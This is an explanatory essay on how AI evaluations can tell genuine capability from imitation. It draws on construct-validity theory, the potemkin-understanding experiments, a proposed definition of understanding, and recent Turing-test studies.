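# Testing the capability that is claimed: how evaluations can tell understanding from imitation in AI

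## What it means for a test to match a claim

AI evaluation means testing artificial intelligence systems to find out what they can do. Much of it relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare systems. One popular benchmark, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, from anatomy to law, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Developers publish benchmark scores to show progress, and customers use them to choose a product. The European Union's AI Act also incorporates benchmarks in several key provisions, as Carro, Mester and colleagues note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025).

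People who quote an AI system's test score usually want to make a broader claim, such as that the system reasons or has a physician's judgment. In *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, a report for *Science News*, Ananya quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on how a machine may beat people on a benchmark named after a general ability without beating them at the ability itself.

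Psychologists have long worked on this gap, because nobody can observe reasoning or judgment directly in people either. They call such a property a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence for a claim about it. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) describes a century of disagreement that led to a consensus definition of validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a given use. The definition comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by the American Psychological Association and two sister bodies. AI developers often miss that, under this definition, no test is valid in itself. The *Standards* call the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect, since the same scores can be good evidence for one claim and worthless for another.

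A rough rule follows. A test supports a claim to the extent that a system without the claimed ability would probably fail it.

### The chain from claim to conclusion

Suppose somebody claims that a model understands what it reads. The construct is reading comprehension. A test designer picks a task that should depend on it, such as answering questions about short passages, and a metric, such as the percentage of correct answers. The conclusion drawn from that percentage should match the original claim.

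A test can fail to match a claim at any step between the two. The construct may be so vague that people use the same word to mean different things. The metric may also fail to measure what the designer cared about, which is why Carro and colleagues separate the criterion (what makes an answer good, such as correctness or coherence) from the metric (a formula that puts a number on the criterion). An evaluator who confuses the two cannot ask whether the formula suits the purpose. For example, if the criterion is a faithful summary and the metric counts words shared with a reference summary, a system can omit a "not", reverse the meaning, and lose almost no points.

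The most studied mismatch is between construct and task, and the standard account of it is Messick's, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). A test can cover too little of the construct, which Messick called construct underrepresentation. The *Standards* give the example of an anxiety test that measures only bodily reactions and leaves out what people feel and think. A test can also reward something other than the construct, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. This can lower scores, as when a history exam is written in difficult English and some students read poorly, or raise them, as when a musician taking a sight-reading exam has already practised the piece. Messick held that both threats operate in all assessments, so the sensible question about any benchmark is how badly it suffers from each.

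A similar case to the musician's occurs in AI. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which researchers proposed in 2011 as a test of common sense, tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. For example, if a storm drops a tree through a roof and "it" must be repaired, does "it" mean the tree or the roof? Text about repaired roofs is much more common than text about repaired trees, so a model can pick the more likely pairing without using common sense. Ananya reports that Yanai Elazar and colleagues checked this in 2021 by altering the sentences until they were nonsense. A model called RoBERTa still chose the "right" answer at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which showed that the wording contained clues to the answers.

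### Two systems that both score 100%

Suppose one system has memorised all 10,000 sums of two two-digit numbers (counting 00 to 99, so 100 × 100 pairs), and another can add. If both are tested on the whole set, both will score 100%. Since a perfect score was certain for either system, the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 1. A tester who thought it a toss-up which system was which should still think so, however many times the test is repeated.

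If the test uses six-digit sums instead, there are a million times a million possible questions, counting from 000000, and practically none is in the memorised table. The memoriser has to guess. Its best guess is 999,999, the most common total, which is right about once in a million tries. If the adder gets one sum in a hundred wrong, a single correct answer multiplies the odds that the system is an adder rather than a memoriser by nearly a million, which 10,000 badly chosen questions could not do.

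Memorising sums can be part of knowing how to add. Children learn the one-digit sums by heart and then learn to carry. A system with the 10,000-sum table and a rule for carrying could work through six-digit sums two digits at a time, and it would be strange to deny that it can add. The longer sums test whether the system has anything besides the table.

Nor is the two-digit test a bad test. If the claim is "this system gives the right total for any two numbers below 100", then the 10,000 sums settle it completely, and how the system gets there is irrelevant. The trouble starts when someone runs that test and reports that the system can add. (Six-digit sums have their own limit. A system could do them all and still not know, given a story about apples, that addition is what the story calls for.)

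Something similar happened with multiplication in real models, though they are now several generations old. Ananya reports that when Nouha Dziri's team tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models were perfect on one- and two-digit multiplication but got hardly any of the four- and five-digit problems right. That alone proves little, since most people would also fail at five digits without paper. So the team trained GPT-3 further on nearly all the problems up to four digits by two digits, and gave it worked steps for the smaller ones. It was near-perfect on problems from its training but did poorly on new ones. Even where the final answer was right, the working could be completely wrong, which fits recall much better than calculation.

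### Four claims that people run together

Most praise of an AI system's expertise mixes up four claims, each of which needs its own kind of test.

| Claim | Kind of test it needs | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It passes for an expert | An imitation test: judges or a similarity score compare its output with what an expert would produce | Whether the answers are right, and whether the system could produce them for a new case |
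| It knows how sure to be | A calibration test: the system states a confidence with each answer, and the tester checks how often answers at each level prove right | Whether it knows much. A system can be exactly as unsure as it ought to be about everything |
| It rarely errs gravely | A severity test: each wrong answer counts according to the harm it would cause | How often it is wrong in small ways, and how often it avoided trouble by declining to answer |
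| It copes with the unfamiliar | Tasks that it cannot solve by recalling or lightly adapting examples from its training | Whether it notices when it is out of its depth |

A system can easily satisfy one claim and fail another. A weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every morning will be well calibrated over the years, but the forecasts won't show whether tomorrow is more likely than usual to be wet. A medical chatbot could write like a consultant and answer 98 questions in 100 correctly, but recommend a fatal dose in the other two. It would rank near the top of a table based on accuracy, but a hospital would want to see the two fatal answers.

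### Competence and performance

The memoriser passes the test without being able to add, but a system that can add may also fail. The real adder will fail every six-digit test if its display has room for only four characters, even though it adds correctly.

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows or is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language: a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied it to AI, mainly to image recognition. Two systems can perform alike for different underlying reasons, which is the familiar complaint about benchmarks. They can also perform differently despite having similar competence, because something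 peripheral interferes. Firestone argues that people who test machines neglect this second possibility, and it probably does get less attention than the first.

One of his cases comes from developmental psychology. Babies drop their toys with no apparent thought for gravity, yet they stare measurably longer, as if surprised, when psychologists show them an object floating without support. The babies knew something about falling objects, but poor control of their hands hid it. In a machine example, image classifiers confidently labelled images of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". A classifier has to pick from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer "grey bars on a swirl". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such a list too, the people picked the machine's label more often than chance. This weakens what had looked like proof that such systems see nothing as people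 do, but the agreement was only partial, so some of the contrast remains.

A failure becomes evidence of a missing ability once the tester has removed the other things that could have caused it. Psychologists once wondered whether chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech, so they raised one among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone gives a similar example from machines. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, a trivial task for people, and all nine did about as well as chance. Sharpness of vision did not explain the failure, and a restricted list of labels could not either, since the task had only two possible answers. Those networks were of an early kind, and the finding doesn't carry over to later systems, but the method of ruling out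 other causes does.

Testers can also be unfair by scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". For example, a model may fail a reasoning puzzle that most people also fail.

### Three accounts of construct validity

All this assumes that adding, or reasoning, is a real capability that a test can measure. That assumption is uncontroversial for addition but disputed for reasoning, and three schools of thought have different requirements for accepting the claim that a model reasons.

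The oldest of these accounts is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They held that saying what a construct is means stating the laws that tie it to observable things and to other constructs, which together form a "nomological network". In their example, a test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, it should also correlate with an established anxiety scale (in their example it does, at 0.68) and with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45). If it measures ambition, it should correlate with career aims and social class, and it doesn't. They also discussed a check that suits AI well. If coaching raises a pupil's test scores without improving her schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. On this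 account, supporting the claim that a model reasons requires a worked-out theory of what reasoning goes with, and scores that fit it.

The second account, given by Messick and by Kane (2013) in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, is that one validates an argument. Anyone who claims that a model reasons has to write out each inference from its answers to that interpretation, and from the interpretation to the use of the score. They also have to state the assumptions behind each inference and show that each is plausible. Messick counted the social consequences of using the score as part of the evidence. "It reasons, so it may screen asylum claims" would need much more support than "it reasons, so it may suggest chess puzzles".

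*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that earlier accounts of validity are too complicated. It proposes that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. For a test of a model's reasoning, this means that something in the model must be its reasoning, and differences in it must cause differences in the scores. On this account, research on validity should study how the attribute produces the answers rather than how it correlates with other attributes.

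Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that the first account, based on nomological networks, is the best available for large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots). He says the causal account leaves it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, beyond behaving in ways that resemble it. Researchers who study the internal workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow abilities, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers. He also says that the argument-based account offers little help in working out what is being measured, and that Kane himself thought theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network.

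Freiesleben's own procedure starts with a network and then builds the tests. For reasoning, he borrows a network from the psychology of human abilities, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. In that theory, reasoning is a weighted composite of narrower tasks, such as continuing number sequences, judging syllogisms and planning. The researcher builds a benchmark for each task, averages the scores using the theory's weights, and checks across many models whether the reasoning score rises with working memory and is unrelated to emotional intelligence, as the theory predicts. If the pattern fails, either the benchmark or the theory is wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. He adds that psychologists struggle to get the same people to take dozens of tests, while researchers can give a model as many as they like.

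Those on the causal side answer, in a line Freiesleben quotes, that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben replies that if a real cause exists, it will show up in correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition. That is true, but the memoriser also meets a necessary condition when it gets two-digit sums right. If models differed only in how many test answers they had absorbed, their scores for reasoning and working memory would rise together, as the theory predicts. Their emotional-intelligence scores would rise too, which should make researchers suspicious, unless they decide that the network for machines differs from the one for people, as Freiesleben allows it may. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, Lin (2027) raises the same worry that good statistics do not settle what, if anything, in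 the model the score refers to.

The strongest reply from the argument-based tradition is that a network defines a term, whereas people act on conclusions drawn from scores. A reasoning score could fit its network perfectly without justifying letting the model fill in tax returns. Freiesleben partly accepts this. He wants a separate check that the score predicts performance on the intended job, and he expects his account to need help from the argument-based tradition when legal and ethical uses become central. This concession seems more important than he suggests, because many people who read benchmark scores today are already deciding whether to use the system. Some theorists would drop the networks altogether. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* argues for replacing them with pragmatic theories judged by how well they explain.

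### Two meanings of "understanding"

Researchers are divided in the same way over "understanding", the word that causes the most trouble. Some define it by behaviour, so that a system understands a sentence if it responds correctly in every situation where the meaning matters, including new ones. Erik Arakelyan's team took this approach, as Ananya recounts. They reworded sentences that language models had classified correctly, keeping the meaning the same. A model that understood the sentences would give the same answers, but the models changed as many as 58% of their answers on sentences from outside the training data.

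Others define understanding by inner process, so the system has to reach the answer by working with what the sentence means. They treat right answers only as a sign of understanding, and for them Dziri's examination of the intermediate steps is a more relevant test. The APA *Standards* are compatible with both views. If a test claims to measure mathematical reasoning, it matters whether people reason or apply a recipe that happens to fit those items. If the claim is only that they can solve the problem, any method that solves it is enough.

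People who define understanding by behaviour and people who define it by internal process agree that a system that has memorised sums and fails at six digits does not understand addition. They disagree about a system that gets every sum right, at any length, by a method nobody would recognise as adding. It understands addition by the behavioural definition, but by the other definition no number of correct sums could settle the question, and somebody would have to examine how the system produces its answers.

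## Why an exam that works for people may not work for a model

Schools can test understanding without defining it. A chemistry teacher asks thirty questions out of the thousands she could ask, and a pupil who gets them all right has nearly always learned the chemistry. The exam can be short because exam writers know a good deal about how pupils go wrong. Test makers build in that knowledge by trying candidate questions on a sample of students and keeping the ones that separate stronger students from weaker ones, as the learning scientist Jeremy Roschelle describes in Communications of the ACM. Because they choose the questions by testing them on people, those questions may not separate a capable AI model from a shallow one.

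*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal argument for why an exam that works for people may not work for a model, then measures how often models fail in the way the argument predicts.

### Keystone sets

In the paper's framework, a concept is a set of rules for sorting things. "Haiku" is a concept because it sorts poems into haiku and everything else. "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809" is a fact, not a concept, because it gives no rule that extends to new cases. An interpretation of a concept is any complete way of doing the sorting. For haiku, it assigns a yes or no to every possible poem and every possible definition. Exactly one interpretation is correct, and for haiku the paper takes it to be three lines of five, seven and five syllables.

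Nobody can check a reader's verdict on every possible poem, and the number of possible interpretations is enormous. If the world contained only 20 poems, there would be about a million ways (2 to the power of 20) to sort them into haiku and non-haiku, and a reader who judged two poems correctly could hold any of 262,144 interpretations. But people's misunderstandings are few and consistent. Someone who believes the pattern is 5-8-5 will get haiku wrong in the same way every time. Suppose people hold only the first four interpretations below, and an examiner shows them two poems, neither of which contains a hyphen.

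| What the reader takes a haiku to be | Is this 5-7-5 poem about a bus a haiku? | Is this 4-4-4 poem about a frog a haiku? |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | Yes | No |
| Three lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | No | No |
| Any poem of three lines | Yes | Yes |
| Three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, about nature | No | No |
| Three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, or any poem with a hyphen | Yes | No |

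Of the first four readers, only the one who is right answers "yes" and then "no". The reader who accepts any three lines would pass if asked only about the bus poem, and the other two mistaken readers would pass if asked only about the frog poem. The two poems together form what Mancoridis and colleagues call a keystone set, a minimal set of questions that no person who misunderstood the concept would answer entirely correctly.

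No person would hold the fifth interpretation. A system that sorted poems this way would pass the exam, then accept a forty-syllable poem because it contained "well-lit". The two questions catch the three mistakes they were meant to catch, but not this one.

To conclude from a perfect score that a test taker understands, the examiner has to assume something about the test taker. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, keystones are valid for models if the set of interpretations models can hold is the same as the set people can hold. A keystone would also work if models made only some of the mistakes people make, because it would still catch all of them. But it would miss a mistake that people don't make if that mistake gave the right answers on the exam. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

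Even if the argument is right, exam scores can still predict how a model will do on similar questions. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of questions from AP exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, should get about 95% on another such sample. The premise is needed to infer from that score how well the model can do everything else the subject involves, and few people would care about the exam without that inference.

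### Defining 32 concepts, then using them

The researchers used a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku has understood haiku. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory such as strict dominance, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. They graded the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could use the concept.

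In the classification task, the model had to classify each example as a true instance or not. Some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training ended. Doctoral students in economics supplied the games. The examples of bias were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the answer key was the majority verdict of psychologists on each post. In the generation task, the model had to produce an instance under constraints, such as one about friendship that used dialogue and the word "gravity". In the editing task, the model had to turn an example into an instance or a non-instance, for example by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

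The failure rates, called potemkin rates, were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing, but the classifying rate is on a different scale. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them right, so the team doubled the classification error to make guessing equal 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong, whereas 0.40 on the other two tasks means 40% were wrong. Classifying looks like the hardest task if the rates are compared directly, but it had the smallest share of wrong answers.

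Doubling the error rate is a way to estimate how often a model was guessing. If a model knows some answers and flips a coin for the rest, it will get half of the coin flips wrong, so twice its error rate is the share of questions on which it guessed. By this estimate, the models were guessing more than half the time. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the doubling looks like a way to inflate the numbers. Real errors are probably less random than coin flips, so the undoubled error rate of 27.5% is the safer figure to quote.

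Results also varied widely around the averages. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every game-theory generation task, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of the generation tasks on biases. Each model produced only one example per concept, so each of these figures is based on about a dozen answers at most. Four-fifths of the edits concerned game theory, so the overall editing rate mainly reflects that domain.

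### Letting the model mark its own work

GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to write in it, supplied a word that did not rhyme. When asked about that word, the model correctly answered that it did not rhyme. The team found this kind of inconsistency the strangest.

To measure how common such contradictions are, the researchers had nine models produce five true and five false examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate query, whether its examples were genuine. The overall incoherence score was 0.22, again doubled so that 1 means chance, so the models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. Two models built to reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. A low score shows only that a model is consistent, since a model that always wrongly took haiku to be 5-8-5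 would never contradict itself.

A second automated procedure started from MMLU questions. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and produce a subtly wrong version of each answer. The same model then graded the answers in fresh queries. If it understood the concept, it should have accepted the answers it meant to be right and rejected the ones it had made wrong. The overall failure rate was 0.62 on the doubled scale, which means that about 31% of the grades were wrong. In one case, Claude correctly identified second cousins, wrote a new question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but did not accept that answer when grading it.

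The paper calls this figure a lower bound because at least one of the answer and the grade must be wrong when they disagree, while a wrong answer that the model wrongly approves goes unnoticed. This is sound as a bound on errors, but not every error may be a misunderstanding. Somebody who miscounts the generations in a family tree may still know what a cousin is. The two procedures also do not seem to measure the same thing, since o3-mini hardly ever contradicted itself about its own examples but had a failure rate of 0.66 here.

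### People who can define what they cannot use

The obvious objection is that people do this too. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* points out that students memorise definitions and standard problems and pass exams without understanding much. Roschelle once sat on a plane next to a housepainter who had taught himself physics from encyclopedias. The man talked about physics enthusiastically, knew a great deal and could probably have defined momentum, but he struggled to trace an answer back to first principles.

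This weakens the experiment, which assumes that one definition is enough to be a keystone for people. It doesn't affect the formal argument, which covers only what follows if a set of questions is a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues concede part of the point: nobody would trust a student who recites the quadratic formula until she has used it a few times. So they simulated a stricter exam, in which a model had to define the concept and also classify several examples correctly, and checked whether it could then answer ten further questions. Lengthening the exam brought only modest gains. But ten correct answers in a row is a strict requirement, since a model that is right 95% of the time on each question would meet it only 60% of the time.

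The study most needs a human comparison. The team did not measure how people who had defined the concepts correctly would do on the same tasks. The paper prints examples of errors that people who know the concept would supposedly not make, but the team picked them for that purpose. Some of the tasks look hard for anyone. One requires a three-by-three game in which every payoff is different and an exact number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player can do better without another doing worse. A model may fail there because it loses track of the payoffs, even if it understands the concept, which is again Firestone's point about performance and competence.

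The biases raise a different problem, because the answer key is the majority judgment of a panel of three psychologists. A model is marked wrong if it disagrees with that majority about, for instance, whether a young man worried by his girlfriend's secrecy over her phone is showing naive cynicism. Six of the seven models did worst at classifying in this domain, where the answer key is most open to dispute. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9% of the game-theory examples and 41% of the biases. The 41% would be unremarkable if other psychologists also disagreed with the panel a third of the time.

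The study shows that these models often stated a rule and then broke it. People who know the rule would plausibly break it less often, especially for rhymes and syllables, but this is an assumption that the experiment did not test.

### Whether newer models still do it

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there seems to be no direct replication on 2026 models. The best counter-evidence is *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, September 2026), which tested nine models that anyone can download on about 2,200 questions and reported recall, conceptual and applied questions separately. The strongest models showed almost no gap. On the high-school questions, OSS-120b scored 99% on recall and 97% on application, and Gemma 4 31b scored 98% and 99%. The two weakest models scored 7 to 10 points lower on application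 than on recall. Llama 3.1 8b, for example, fell from 83% to 75% at high-school level.

Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70b. In one, it scored 93% to 94% on applied science questions. In Mancoridis and colleagues' study, after defining a concept correctly, it misclassified about 28% of examples and failed 43% of the generation tasks. The same model can show a large gap or a negligible one, depending on the task.

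The science benchmark is easy, however. At least 95% of the answers to most of its questions were right, which leaves little room for any gap to appear. A language model wrote the questions and another graded the answers. OSS-120b, which scored highest, was also one of the three models that vetted the questions. The team dropped the questions on which those models disagreed, but there were only about 45 at each school level, so the advantage was small. A former science teacher on the team reviewed 240 of the questions and found no diagrams and no data to interpret. "Applied" here may mean little more than a textbook example in words. Schroeder and colleagues claim only to have measured performance, not competence.

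Other recent work finds similar gaps between related abilities. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested the theory that models are very good at recognising correct definitions, and the results contradicted it. The models identified terms used in the wrong context, but they had trouble identifying incomplete definitions and rejected some correct ones. So a model that can write a good definition may still be unable to recognise one, which makes the definition weaker evidence of understanding than it seemed. Riemer et al. (2025), in *Position*, report a similar split in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and intend. Models that are good at predicting a partner's behaviour may be poor at adapting their own to it, and the reverse can also happen.

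*The Grounding Gap* (2026) bears on the premise that models and people have similar concepts. It repeated, with 21 models, two psychology experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts. The models mentioned internal states less often than people do and abstract properties more often. Their lists correlated well with one another's but poorly with people's, and larger models came no closer to people. The models did show a reasonable grasp of the same categories when asked to rate concepts, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the difference, and listing unusual properties is not in itself a misunderstanding. But if models organise concepts in a way that is common among models and uncommon among people, their misunderstandings are unlikely to be exactly the ones people have.

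### A definition with room for error

Mancoridis and colleagues formally define understanding a concept as holding the correct interpretation of it, which means reaching the right verdict in every case. An awkward consequence is that a person who misjudges one poem in a million doesn't understand haiku. Everyone makes occasional mistakes, so the important question is how many mistakes, and of what kind, are compatible with understanding.

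Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, propose an answer. They begin by observing that nobody simply understands. People understand arithmetic, or magnetism, or Buddhism. So the tester first fixes a domain: a set of questions, a probability of drawing each one (which lets common or important questions count for more), the permitted answers, and a score from 0 to 1 for each answer. Natural rewordings of a question belong to the domain as well. An answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". A system understands the domain if it meets two conditions:

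- its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7
- the probability of a ridiculous answer to a randomly drawn question stays under a very low cap, such as 0.001

A history tutor that averages 0.95 fails if it puts the Second World War in the twelfth century once in every fifty answers, while one that averages 0.75 passes if it never gets a date wrong by more than a month. "I don't know" is always a permitted answer, but its score depends on the question. It may be a ridiculous answer to "what is 1 + 1?", but it is an excellent answer to whether P equals NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science.

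This approach avoids the problem with keystones by drawing questions at random from the domain instead of relying on clever ones. Random sampling limits how much worse the system is likely to do on the questions that weren't asked. This guarantee requires only that the draws be independent, so it holds whatever mistakes the system is prone to, human or otherwise. For example, a system that is confused by hyphens would fail about as often as hyphens appear in the questions. However, the exam has to be much longer, and may need thousands of questions to rule out rare ridiculous answers.

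A lot depends on who decides which questions belong in the domain. Leyton-Brown and Shoham mention the danger that question writers will leave out things too obvious to ask. They are not sure this is serious, because a system without common sense should eventually fail on the sophisticated questions too. The potemkin results are a reason to worry more than they do. Models correctly explained anapests and Nash equilibria but then made mistakes on examples of them. An examiner who assumed that anyone able to define a term could recognize an instance of it would have left those examples out.

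### What an explanation is worth

Leyton-Brown and Shoham reduce the number of questions needed by asking the system to explain its answers, as school exams often do. Suppose half the domain is multiplication and half is literature. Asked for 37 × 48, the system gives the product and a correct general procedure for multiplying. If it actually multiplies that way, the tester can give it credit for the whole multiplication half and use the remaining questions on literature.

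Only half the domain is still uncertain, so any margin of error in the literature score counts half as much in the total. The margin of error on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it normally takes four times as many. Testing only literature therefore takes a quarter as many questions as testing the full domain to reach the same margin of error in the total. The bound on ridiculous answers shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of questions, so reaching the same bound takes about half as many.

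An explanation here has to be an unambiguous procedure, such as a program, an equation or a lookup table, rather than a plausible paragraph. Leyton-Brown and Shoham show why with a puzzle they gave ChatGPT in November 2023. Event B took place during event A, and event C began after A began and ended before B ended. They asked whether B or C began first, which the information doesn't settle. ChatGPT worked through the facts in tidy numbered steps and answered B. When asked whether it was sure, it apologised, produced another set of steps, and answered C.

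The argument also assumes that the system really used the procedure it gave, and that it would apply that procedure reliably to every question the procedure covers. The paper states both assumptions openly and calls the second even more optimistic than the first. The ABAB exchange shows why. GPT-4o correctly explained the rhyme scheme, which is close to giving a procedure for following it, but didn't follow it. Both assumptions are safe when the explanation is a program and a computer runs it, because the program then produces all the answers. They are much less safe when a model describes long multiplication but gets the product some other way, as the models in Dziri's multiplication study apparently did when they reached right answers through wrong working.

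People who define understanding by inner process would object to the whole approach, because an enormous table with a good answer to every question in the domain would meet both conditions, yet in their view understand nothing. Leyton-Brown and Shoham reply, following the pragmatist philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, that a concept's meaning lies in its practical effects, so if two systems answer alike in every case, there is no further fact about which of them understands. They cite Potts and colleagues (2021) as opponents, who hold that behavioural tests are fallible and easy to game, and that examining a system's internals or how its symbols map onto things is more conclusive. Leyton-Brown and Shoham find these alternatives too vague to apply. They ask, for example, whether any database of linked facts would qualify if understanding requires a mapping from words to meanings.

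That is a fair challenge, and nobody could build the table for any interesting domain. But the objector can also point to the first of the two assumptions. An explanation lets the tester ask fewer questions only if the system really used the procedure, which is a claim about its inner process. A pragmatist could instead assume only that future answers will agree with the procedure. The tester would then need a reason to expect this, and could get one only by looking inside the system or by asking the questions that the explanation was supposed to make unnecessary.

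## Imitation tests: passing for a person, an expert or a consensus

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game, now called the Turing test, that checks whether people can tell a machine's messages from a person's. He hoped to avoid the dispute about inner processes, since nobody running the test has to define thinking or look inside the machine.

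Many tests that aren't called Turing tests are also imitation tests. Examples include asking customers which of two chatbots sounds more like a lawyer and counting how often a model's moral verdicts match survey answers.

### Turing's game

In Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The woman tries to help the judge, and the man tries to pass for a woman. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part.

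Turing defined success by comparison, asking whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" with the machine as with the man (quoted in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026). Organisers of later contests have often instead used a prediction from Turing's paper, that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Turing offered this as a forecast, not a pass mark, but the organisers of a 2014 event relied on it when they announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed.

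A pass shows that a particular group of judges, with the time they had and the questions they asked, could not tell the machine from the people it was compared with. The same machine might fail with other judges or more time. Concluding that it thinks requires a further inference, and recent runs of the game help to show how well a pass supports that inference.

### The same model with and without a persona

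The best-known result comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at once, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then said which was the person. The players were 126 students at UC San Diego and 158 online workers, who took turns as judge and human witness. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, and the median conversation had eight messages.

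Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two prompts. The bare prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, and supplied recent news and facts about the game. The persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a run of 15-minute games that used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

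| System | Picked as the human, 5-minute games | Picked as the human, 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, bare prompt | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, bare prompt | 36% | – |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, bare prompt | 21% | – |

If the judges had been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have picked it about half the time. They picked it 73% of the time, so they were responding to a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it, and reversing every verdict would have given the right answer in nearly three games out of four. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that a judge compares each witness with a mental picture of how people and AI write, and a machine can fit the picture of a person better than a real person does.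 Some judges even chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. GPT-4.5 had been told to play a slangy 19-year-old, while the human witnesses had no script, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether the humans would have matched it if given the same instruction.

The judges rarely tested what Turing would have recognised as intellect. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in 12%. When they gave reasons, they most often mentioned the style of the writing, such as a typo. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human for not knowing something, so a model with broad knowledge has to appear ignorant of some things to win.

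The persona matters most for interpreting the result. GPT-4.5 had the same abilities under both prompts, but the instructions about slang and shyness doubled its score, so the score doesn't measure intelligence. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which mostly turns the user's own words back into questions, yet few people would call the two equally intelligent. A low score here is weak evidence of a missing ability because, as Firestone argued, something peripheral can spoil the performance.

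Jones and Bergen don't think the persona undermines the pass. Every program needs instructions, and a language model without any would fail simply because it would say it was an AI. They also argue that tricks of style can explain a machine's loss but not its win, because a winner has to seem more human than half the people it is compared with. This seems right for conversation, since a program that could only make typos would not reach 73%. Winning doesn't show that a program is intelligent, though, and they suggest reading the test as a measure of "humanlikeness" instead. Bergen adds, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models can seem human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

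### A game with no time limit

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result. They ran 37 games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand in which a judge had to tell a person from GPT-4-Turbo. The judges had no time limit, and nobody took part twice. The judge identified the machine in 36 of the 37 games.

They also ran the man-and-woman game, which almost nobody does, so they could apply Turing's standard, which is that judges should be wrong as often with the machine as with the man. In the man-and-woman game, 16 of 37 judges were right, about what guessing would produce. The other 21 were wrong, compared with only one wrong judgment with the machine, so GPT-4-Turbo failed by a wide margin.

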